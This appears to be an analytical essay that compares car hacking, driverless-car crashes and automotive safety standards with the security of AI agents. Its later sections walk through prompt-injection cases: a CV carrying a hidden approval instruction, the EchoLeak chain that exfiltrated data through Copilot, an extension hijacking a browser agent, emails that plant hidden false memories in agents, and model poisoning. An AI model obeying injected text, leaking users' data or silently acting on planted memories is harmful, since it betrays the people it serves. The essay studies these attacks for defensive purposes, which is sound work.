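The researchers forged messages of the kind that a car's parking and collision-prevention systems send, and the steering or brakes responded. None of these attacks depended on the systems making a mistake, such as misjudging a parking space. But if the cars had lacked such functions, the forged messages would have had no effect. A car that always parks itself well is just as exposed, so testing how well it parks would not have revealed this risk.

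Some attacks didn't require features that let software brake or steer. Koscher and colleagues had interfered with a car's brakes before such features were common, and Miller and Valasek had done so in the Ford by exploiting a weakness. In their survey, the two claim only that attacks are likely to be easier where the manufacturer has already built in such features. They also believe the features make driving safer, so removing them would be a poor fix.

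Built-in limits also restricted what hackers could do. The Prius braked when it received forged messages in the name of its collision-prevention system. The Jeep's better-designed brake controller detected that the forged messages contradicted the genuine ones and turned collision prevention off. In their 2015 paper, Valasek and Miller report full control of the Jeep's steering only at slow speed, because they relied on maintenance functions that the car blocked at higher speeds. That limit didn't last, as Miller's later article describes control of steering and braking "at speed" after further research.

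### Repairs in the car and in the phone network

Fiat Chrysler had known about part of the problem for a year and a half. According to a chronology its American company gave the regulator (FCA US, 2015), an outside firm's security test in January 2014 found a port unintentionally left open on the radio. The supplier began work on improvements at once, and new 2015 models got the first of them from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models got theirs in July 2015, days before the *Wired* article.

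That update changed the radio's software so that it no longer accepted outside connections by default. The other repair was made outside the car, by Sprint, the phone company that connected these cars to the internet. Sprint blocked access to the open port, first as a test in one market on 22 July and then in the rest of the country the next day. Owners didn't have to do anything and lost no services.

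Sprint protected all the cars from long-range attack in two days, but the update took much longer to reach them. Owners could install it from a USB drive or have a dealer do it. By late October 2015 the company had recorded repairs to 537,305 of 1,416,376 cars, about 38%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The total did not reach 1,397,612, almost 99%, until the July 2017 filing, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

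But the network repair was also incomplete, because it left the flaw in every car that hadn't received the update, and someone close enough could still reach it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company estimated the remaining range at about 30 metres and said that only the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the mobile hotspot were exposed.

Both repairs closed routes into the Jeep. Fiat Chrysler's description of the update mentions the radio's ports and firewall, but not the chip that accepted unchecked software or the steering and brake controllers that accepted network messages without verifying them. The attack had also required each of these weaknesses. Fiat Chrysler and Sprint reasonably fixed what they could fix quickly. Miller was just as troubled that the Jeep never reported a problem or took any significant defensive action during the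 researchers' hundreds of successful attacks.

Fiat Chrysler told the regulator that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle, while Valasek and Miller said the attack needed no physical contact with the car. A distinction that Checkoway and colleagues had already drawn reconciles these accounts. An attacker needs a car of the same model to study while preparing the attack, but may not need access to the victim's car to carry it out. Getting a car to study mostly takes money and patience. Confusing the two kinds of access in a threat model makes a remote attack look much harder than it is.

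Fiat Chrysler maintained that the vulnerability was not legally a "defect", but agreed to a recall after NHTSA asked for one. The company knew of no attacks outside research. When NHTSA opened its own inquiry, described in its *ODI Resume* (2015), it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file. It also planned to ask the radio's manufacturer whether other carmakers had bought similar units, which was sensible because much of the risk came from that purchased part.

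### When the way in is the manufacturer's website

Later flaws were in carmakers' own systems rather than in the cars. In 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues reported weaknesses in Kia's web systems that let them locate, unlock and start many Kia cars using only the licence plate. Kia's servers had given them a dealer's access. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar problem at Subaru. They could unlock and start cars, and read a year of a car's location history, through a website meant for employees. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published.

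In these cases the car's own software worked as designed. It carried out a genuine command from the manufacturer's server, much as a mail server accepts a stolen access token. Valasek and Miller's survey would have missed the problem, because it covered only entry points in the car. The location history was stored outside the car, so no improvement to the vehicle could have protected it. Neither group reached the steering or brakes, because the manufacturers had not given the web services control over them. The companies could fix the problem on their own servers.

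### A control unit and a model

Some of this applies directly to AI agents. A firm may have a good reason to give its email assistant access to a payment system, as carmakers did when they added automatic parking, but that power is also available to anyone who can influence the assistant. The firm may also have bought the assistant, the mail tool and the payment system from different companies, none of which has tested the combination. If the firm finds a flaw, cutting off outside access may be much faster than fixing every copy of the software.

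The analogy with AI is weaker for the component that receives the message. A brake controller accepts a limited set of messages in a fixed format. An attacker can forge one but can't give it a new meaning. Engineers can list the valid messages, test what each does at different speeds, and block the ones that make no sense. Traffic on car networks is also so regular that Valasek and Miller could build a small device that learned a car's normal pattern and shut the network down when it detected an anomaly. They note that such detection typically works poorly on office networks, where people are involved.

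A language model has no such list. It interprets whatever text it reads, and the same sentence can be an instruction from the user, a line quoted in a report or an instruction planted by an attacker. Checking the sender helps less than it would in a car, because a trusted colleague can forward a hostile message without noticing. When Checkoway and colleagues broke into a car's systems through a song file, they exploited a programming error that turned data into commands. A programmer could correct that error, whereas a language model acts on the content of text as part of its normal operation.

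This also makes the survey's method harder to reuse. Valasek and Miller could rate the entry points and the internal passage separately because different hardware handled each. In the email assistant, the same model reads the hostile message and produces the request to send the file. An analyst can still rate the last stage separately, since an assistant that can't write to outsiders is much like a car whose steering no computer can turn. But a diagram of the connections isn't enough to judge the first two stages, because both depend on how the model responds to what it reads.

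## What changed once cars began to make their own driving decisions?

In the hacked Jeep, a person decided where to go and the brake controller carried out commands. When software drives, it also decides which commands to give. It uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to work out what is on the road, predicts where each object will move, and chooses a speed and a path. Such a car can kill someone even if nobody has hacked it and every part works as designed. The car industry divides these dangers by cause and has written a separate standard for each. AI researchers are proposing similar divisions for agents, so it matters how well this one fits real accidents.

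### Three standards and a regulation

Suppose a car steers into the oncoming lane. Its road camera may have failed. The camera may have worked, but the software mistook a worn line for the edge of the lane. Or an intruder may have got in through the car's phone connection and forged a steering command. A different standard covers each cause.

The failed camera falls under ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the series to hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from random part failures or systematic faults such as software bugs. The manufacturer works out which malfunctions could hurt people and sets an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. It must then produce evidence that the car meets its safety goals. This approach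 assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) explicitly leaves out how well a working system performs.

The worn line falls under ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) wrote for cars that rely on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings. It covers "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification, where the designers never provided for a situation, or limits in performance, where they did but the technology isn't good enough. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 paper, describes the older standard as focused on components inside the car and the newer one as focused on the road outside.

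ISO acknowledges that one could regard an insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, but says it separates the two because they need different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this separation requires engineers to coordinate two sets of work, and that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn a risk target for the whole car into a target for each component.

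Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, both in situations it knows to be dangerous and in those nobody has thought of. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the method as steadily reducing the unknown ones. That takes a lot of driving. If a manufacturer is willing to accept one serious misreading per 10 million kilometres, it needs about 30 million kilometres without any to be 95% confident of meeting the target. (At exactly the target rate, the chance of getting that far without a misreading is e⁻³, or about 5%.)

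The forged command falls under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International. It defines risk by how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do. The manufacturer presents its evidence in a "cybersecurity case", a structured argument that the risks are not unreasonable. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies or cover servers outside the car.

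Manufacturers follow these standards voluntarily, but UN Regulation 155 is binding where governments apply it. According to the security firm VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, it has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a manufacturer to have three things before a vehicle type can be approved: a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cyber risk; a risk assessment that covers how the car's parts interact with each other and with outside systems; and tests showing that the car's protections work. The approval authority repeats some of these tests on a sample vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must report on attacks at least once a year.

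The regulation also lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. They include unnecessary internet ports left open, which was the Jeep's weakness, and unauthorised access to the manufacturer's servers, which was the weakness at Kia and Subaru. A manufacturer that followed only ISO/SAE 21434 could have overlooked the servers.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never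 classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
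| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, the failure to account for jaywalkers was a gap in the specification, and the unstable classification was a performance limitation. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an analysis of malfunctions would have found little. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times.

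The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. At 43 miles an hour, the car needed about 27 metres to stop within Uber's braking limit, and it had only about 20. The system was not designed to brake hard just to lessen a collision it could no longer avoid. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

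The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. This was a problem of integration, because each system could operate the brakes but the car couldn't safely use both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

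The operator was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

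Under the but-for test, better recognition, working Volvo brakes or an attentive operator would each probably have saved Herzberg's life. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. The Board doesn't assign blame, but sorting crashes by probable cause would put this one under human error and omit the recognition failure and the disabled brakes.

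ISO 21448 has an example that closely resembles the Uber crash. In it, harm occurs only if the car misjudges its path, the driver isn't watching, and a camera that should detect the driver's inattention fails to do so. Strictly, though, none of the three standards would have covered Uber's car, because they apply to production vehicles and this was a prototype.

### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

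On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had delayed the replies.

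In a hypothetical example, 50 employees who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 100 requests a minute. If 120 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask for help will wait 12 minutes. Asking for help is cautious for one car, but it causes gridlock when a whole fleet does it at once. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the company treats each car as independent.

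Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His view is reasonable, since no car seems to have misread a signal. But the cars would have sent fewer requests if they had needed confirmation less often, and part of Waymo's fix was an update to give the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

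Losing contact with remote staff altogether would be worse than reaching overloaded ones. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised this possibility, with hundreds of stalled vehicles getting in the way during an earthquake or a flood. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. California has since adopted standards for remote staff. Sierra Daily News reports that the new rules also let emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave. The officials send the order to the manufacturer, so it presumably works only if the manufacturer can still reach its cars.

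ISO 21448 covers remote assistance whenever it affects a car's decisions and could lead to a hazard. An overloaded remote help desk therefore falls under the same standard as a car's failure to recognise a pedestrian, although the first is a problem of connections and the second of perception. ISO/SAE 21434 also deals with connections, but only where somebody attacks them. The industry divides these risks into faults, shortcomings and attacks, so anyone who wanted to separate the risks of a car's decisions from those of its connections would have to sort the risks covered by ISO 21448 into two groups.

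### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's next big problem seems to have come more from its cars' driving decisions. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had been offering in five of its operating areas.

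The DMV's finding describes what the cars did but not why. A car might fail to see the cones, or see them and misjudge what they mean. It might also rely on a map that doesn't show the closure yet, in which case part of the cause is information from outside the car. ISO 21448 includes such information, including maps, in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies wherever it can affect safety.

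The day after the order, Waymo's cars were no longer allowed to drive where the problem had occurred, but their software was no better at recognising a closed lane. ISO 21448 recognises such "functional restrictions" as a safety measure alongside changes to the system. Similarly, a firm might stop an email assistant from writing to outsiders because it sometimes addresses messages to the wrong Mike. This kind of restriction works whatever the cause of the problem, which makes it attractive in an emergency, but its success doesn't reveal the cause. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Waymo's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

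### Stickers on the road

The Uber and Waymo cases involved no attacker. In 2019 researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent produced a case that did, and the standards have trouble classifying it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) studied the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars, which the lab had broken into remotely the year before through a weakness that Tesla then fixed. This time the lab took control of the steering by another electronic route. It also put small stickers on a road and got the car to steer towards the oncoming lane. The sticker attack needed no access to the car's computers. The camera worked, but the software misread what was in front of it.

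Tesla fixed the steering takeover, according to MIT Technology Review, but called the sticker attack unrealistic because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time". It also told the lab that the report did not qualify for a reward under its programme for finding security bugs, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The lab had also set off the windscreen wipers by showing the car an image, and Tesla told Electrek that this was not "a safety or security issue". In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, other experts agreed with Tesla at least about the scope, saying that the sticker attack fell outside the accepted range of attacks on such cars.

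Tesla was right that a driver can override the system, but the crash in Tempe a year earlier is a reason not to rely on drivers to do so. Whether the stickers count as an attack affects who has to deal with them.

ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case, because nothing malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers the effects of road surroundings and of foreseeable misuse by other people on the road, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It would clearly cover the misreading if roadworks had left the same marks by accident, but it probably doesn't here because a person put them there on purpose, even though the camera would deliver the same picture in both cases.

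ISO/SAE 21434 looks more promising because it defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions and doesn't require the attacker to enter a network. But in its overview of the standards, ISO assigns 21434 the attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities", and engineers can disagree about whether imperfect lane reading is one. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) adds that ISO/SAE 21434 focuses on managing risk during development and leaves specific attacks out of scope.

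Regulation 155 lists tampering with a sensor, for example with a magnet, but not altered signs or lane markings. An approval authority could still ask about them, because manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". The listed remedies fit these attacks poorly. Verifying the sender of a message and blocking unauthorised access don't help against someone who repaints a lane marking, because that person sends no digital message and needs no access to the car's systems. The regulation's suggestion to compare data from several sources is better, since a car might detect a mismatch between its camera and its map.

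The stickers are best treated as falling under both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, because each covers something the other lacks. The test-driving argument in ISO 21448 depends on how often a dangerous situation comes up. Thirty million kilometres of clean driving can't show that stickers are a low risk, because somebody could put them up tomorrow even if none ever appeared in testing. ISO/SAE 21434 covers how feasible the attack is, but assessing that would be of little use without knowing how the car reads a road, which is the subject of ISO 21448.

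Making a car better at following worn lane lines can also make it easier to fool, even on a well-maintained road. The lab found that Tesla's system coped well with broken or partly hidden lines. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that this ability seemed to make the system more sensitive to false lines. An engineer who tested only for natural wear would count the change as an improvement and miss the added risk.

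Prompt injection is a similar hard case for AI agents, since the hostile text arrives through the material the agent is supposed to read.

### Analysing safety and security together

Some engineers avoid the question of which standard applies by focusing on the effect of bad sensor data. Under the 2021 framework for sensor attacks, they follow the process in ISO 21448 but assume that an attacker has compromised one or more of the car's sensors. They use a model of the car to see which parts would fail and which would stay safe, then revise the design. The analysis is much the same whether the bad data came from an attacker or from fog, so it can reveal weaknesses that a list of accidental hazards alone would leave out. Manufacturers can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

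Piatek's doctoral thesis (2025) goes further by putting hazards and threats on a single scale, the Weighted Safety Score, with weights that differ between parts of the car industry. In a case study of a motorway driving system, Piatek reports that the combined approach could cut development effort by up to 66.5% and significantly reduce risk. The effort figure is plausible, given the complaint about keeping separate frameworks consistent, but it comes from one case and doesn't count dangers that separate teams had missed. A single score might also rate a common misreading and a rare but devastating attack the same, even though they need different repairs.

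Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the commands that control a system. In her method, systems-theoretic process analysis, the analyst takes a command such as "brake" and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or end it at the wrong time. The analyst looks for causes only after that, and they may include a bug, a misreading, a distracted person or a badly designed connection. Leveson and William Young later extended the method to security, so the causes can also include an attacker.

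For the car that steers into the oncoming lane, this method would put the failed camera, the worn line, the sticker and the forged command on one list. For Uber's test car, the analyst would ask what happens if the driving system fails to brake. Volvo's automatic braking is off and Uber's system gives no warning during its one-second delay, so braking depends on one person watching the road. Uber had a reason for the delay, and both companies had reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. The danger is much easier to see when someone considers those choices together, but it is also much easier to see after the crash. Finding such a combination in a car that hasn't crashed would be a better test of the method.

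## Is prompt injection a fault of the model or of the system around it?

Engineers disagree about whether prompt injection is the fault of the model, for following instructions from an untrusted source, or of whoever connected such an easily manipulated model to a mailbox of private documents.

### One stream of text

When an employee makes a request, the email assistant's scaffold combines the firm's standing instructions, the request and any emails it has fetched into one text. The model receives this text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label the emails as outside material and train the model to take the labels into account. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat the labelled words differently.

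David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model may follow it. The developers meant the CV to be treated as data, but the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for this mixing of trusted and untrusted content. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now use it for jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something its maker forbids. A developer who confuses the two may ignore prompt injection, thinking it only embarrasses the model's maker.

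*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the early research. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro described two kinds of attack, one that makes a model carry out the attacker's task and one that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. Anyone who can write something that an agent will later read, such as an email or a product review, can attempt an indirect attack without using the agent themselves.

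### Why the comparison with SQL misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

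David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Instructions and data can't be sent to a language model separately, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A security team that expects a fix might buy a filter and consider the problem solved, but attackers can rephrase a blocked message in endless ways.

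Willison and David C don't disagree much. The name "prompt injection" refers to the cause, which the attack shares with SQL injection, while the NCSC's objection is about the fix. Even though a complete fix was available, SQL injection attacks kept growing until about 2010, more than a decade after they were first described. David C fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies build language models into most of their software.

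### The case against the model

Suppose a human secretary had the email assistant's job, with the same mailbox, documents and freedom to send mail. A competent secretary wouldn't send a confidential file to a stranger who asked for it. An assistant that would send it has the same access, so it must be worse at judging whose instructions to follow, and better training ought to improve that judgment.

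When Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension through which Claude acts on web pages, it similarly compared prompt injection to the phishing emails that people receive, in a passage quoted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on training alone, but OpenAI has put a lot of work into it. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an internal system that generates injection attacks on a large scale, and said that training against them had materially reduced failures in its newest model (AI Agent Store, 2026).

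The secretary comparison also has a weakness. An attacker gets a few attempts to fool a secretary before the secretary becomes suspicious, but can practise fooling a model in private on a similar agent, and a message that works may work on many firms' assistants. Firms also don't rely on a secretary's judgment alone, and usually limit what the secretary can sign for.

### The confused deputy

The idea that the fault lies in the authority people give a program is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging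 output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", an object that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

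Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too, and they would solve part of the problem. If an employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant could receive a capability for today's mail and nothing else, so a hostile message could do little harm. But if the employee asks it to find a report and send it to a customer, the assistant needs access to the documents and outgoing mail at the same time, and hostile text it reads could make it misuse both. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which did exactly what its user requested, a model can also be wrong about who is making the request.

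For that reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. On this view, the cause is in the model, but most of the protection has to come from the system, where ordinary software should restrict what the agent can do regardless of what the model outputs. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, the assistant could then do only what the firm would let the stranger do.

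Several security companies take a similar view. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, classes filters as "soft" defences and says that cutting an agent's tools and permissions is the only deterministic protection. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) blames browsers with built-in agents for mixing material that ordinary browsers keep strictly apart, such as a random web page and a logged-in bank account. Notebookcheck reports that after the AI company Perplexity blocked its browser agent's access to files, the security firm Zenity got round the fix twice. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says the problem is "not a bug we can patch away."

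OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, these firms sell security, and both camps tend to recommend what they sell. The NCSC sells neither. Its position is the most convincing because it accepts that training helps but doesn't rely on the model being right every time.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison advises people who connect tools to an agent to avoid combining three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, a hostile message can get it to collect private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails even if the model follows the message's instructions.

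The rule is based on the assumption that any model can be fooled, which the record supports. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and several others. One company's training mistake can't explain so many cases. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which a fooled model could send information to the attacker.

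In practice the combination is hard to avoid. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and even a tool that only loads images from the web can be used to send data out. Users also combine tools from different makers, none of whom is responsible for the combination, much as carmakers' suppliers each tested only their own part.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that reads hostile text and has permission to delete files can do a lot of damage without sending anything to anyone.

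### EchoLeak, condition by condition

EchoLeak, the vulnerability that let a hostile email extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three parts of the trifecta. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The table draws on Reddy and Gujral's account to divide the causes in more detail and applies the but-for test to each condition.

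| Condition | Part of the system | If it had not held |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email reached the employee's mailbox | Connectivity | No leak |
| Copilot retrieved the email while answering the employee's own question | Scaffold | No leak |
| Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed it | Scaffold | No leak from this email |
| The model followed the email's instructions | Model | No leak |
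| Copilot could read the employee's other mail and files | Integration | Little worth stealing |
| The filter on Copilot's answers missed a link to an outside address | Scaffold | No leak by this route |
| The program displaying the answer loaded images automatically | Software outside the agent | A leak only if the employee clicked a link |
| An approved Microsoft service would pass a request on to an outside address | Connectivity | A leak only if the employee clicked a link |

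Seven of the eight conditions lie outside the model, but that doesn't make the system seven-eighths responsible, because the count depends on how an analyst divides up the same events. An analyst could combine the two filters into one condition, or split the model's error into failing to recognise the outsider's instructions and complying with them.

The last two rows also show that the answer depends on how the analyst describes the harm. Automatic image loading was a but-for cause of a leak that needed no click, but not of a leak in general, because some employees would have clicked.

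A more serious problem is that the test covers only one email, but Microsoft also had to guard against later ones. If the first filter had caught this message, the attacker could have reworded it. Only a few of the changes would also have stopped a persistent attacker: making the model reliably ignore outsiders' instructions, preventing Copilot from ever reading outside mail alongside internal documents, removing its access to all private data, or removing every way for it to send data out. The last three each remove one part of the trifecta.

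Reddy and Gujral describe two reported changes by Microsoft, both to the software around the model. Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft's customers can keep outside messages out of Copilot's reach in some contexts. Stripping links closes the route that EchoLeak used. Keeping outside messages away from Copilot is the more general fix, since it removes the untrusted content, but Copilot may then miss something relevant that one of the company's own customers wrote.

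This was the second such repair to the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a weakness from February 2024 in which an email could make Copilot search a user's inbox and put the results in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, and about six months later Aim Security had EchoLeak working. When a vendor blocks one route for leaking data at a time, the model remains just as likely to follow injected instructions, and an attacker who finds another route can exploit that.

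*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. With ShadowLeak, the stolen data could leave from the service's own servers, so the customer's security software might record nothing.

### Four disclosures in July 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days, and that the flaw was the same each time. The teams' disclosures don't support the claim of a common flaw very well.

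Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome start tasks that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. This was possible because Anthropic's extension didn't check whether a click came from a person, which The Hacker News (2026) confirmed by examining the code. By default the user still had to approve the task, but with approvals turned off the task ran silently. Anthropic had earlier limited outside callers to nine tasks it had written, and as of 14 July it had not released a complete fix.

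Manifold classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection, which is doubtful because the attacker supplies no text for the model to misread. The attack is much closer to Hardy's compiler, a program with real authority acting for the wrong person. The result was the same with every Claude model on offer. The general problem is not specific to Anthropic. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that in September researchers showed one extension could hijack the AI features of five browser products.

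The second disclosure is prompt injection in the original sense. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a single email to plant a false memory in personal agents that keep notes between sessions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it. Attacks succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Sonnet 4.6. The two agents differ in both model and software, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

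Another July paper, *Bad Memory* (2026), also found that attack success varied substantially by system and model. In its tests of Claude Code and Codex, it was difficult to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its own memory files, but hostile text already in those files could affect current and future sessions. This suggests that the rules for writing to memory deserve as much attention as the model. The trifecta doesn't cover this danger, because a false memory can do harm without any data leaving the system.

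The third disclosure was about changes to products, not an attack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, the add-ons that link Claude and ChatGPT to other companies' services, from mid-May to the end of June. Of these, 931 (37%) changed. Slack's connector, for example, went from 14 tools to 32. In total, 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's input, and 21 read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, and most are probably ordinary product updates. Still, a firm that approved an agent with two parts of the trifecta could find a month later that the agent has all three, even though no one at the firm decided to add the third.

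In the fourth case, the weakness was in the model. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a researcher secretly corrupted an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter, for under $100 in about an hour. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Such a model is corrupted before anyone connects it to anything. Restricting its tools would limit what it could do, but the sensible fix is to check where a model came from before installing it.

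In all four cases, somebody trusted a click, a memory, a connector or a model without checking it properly. The same flaw exists in the Jeep's brake controller and in a mail server that accepts a stolen token. Describing the flaw this generally doesn't help an engineer much, because each of the four cases would need a different repair.

### What criminals have done so far

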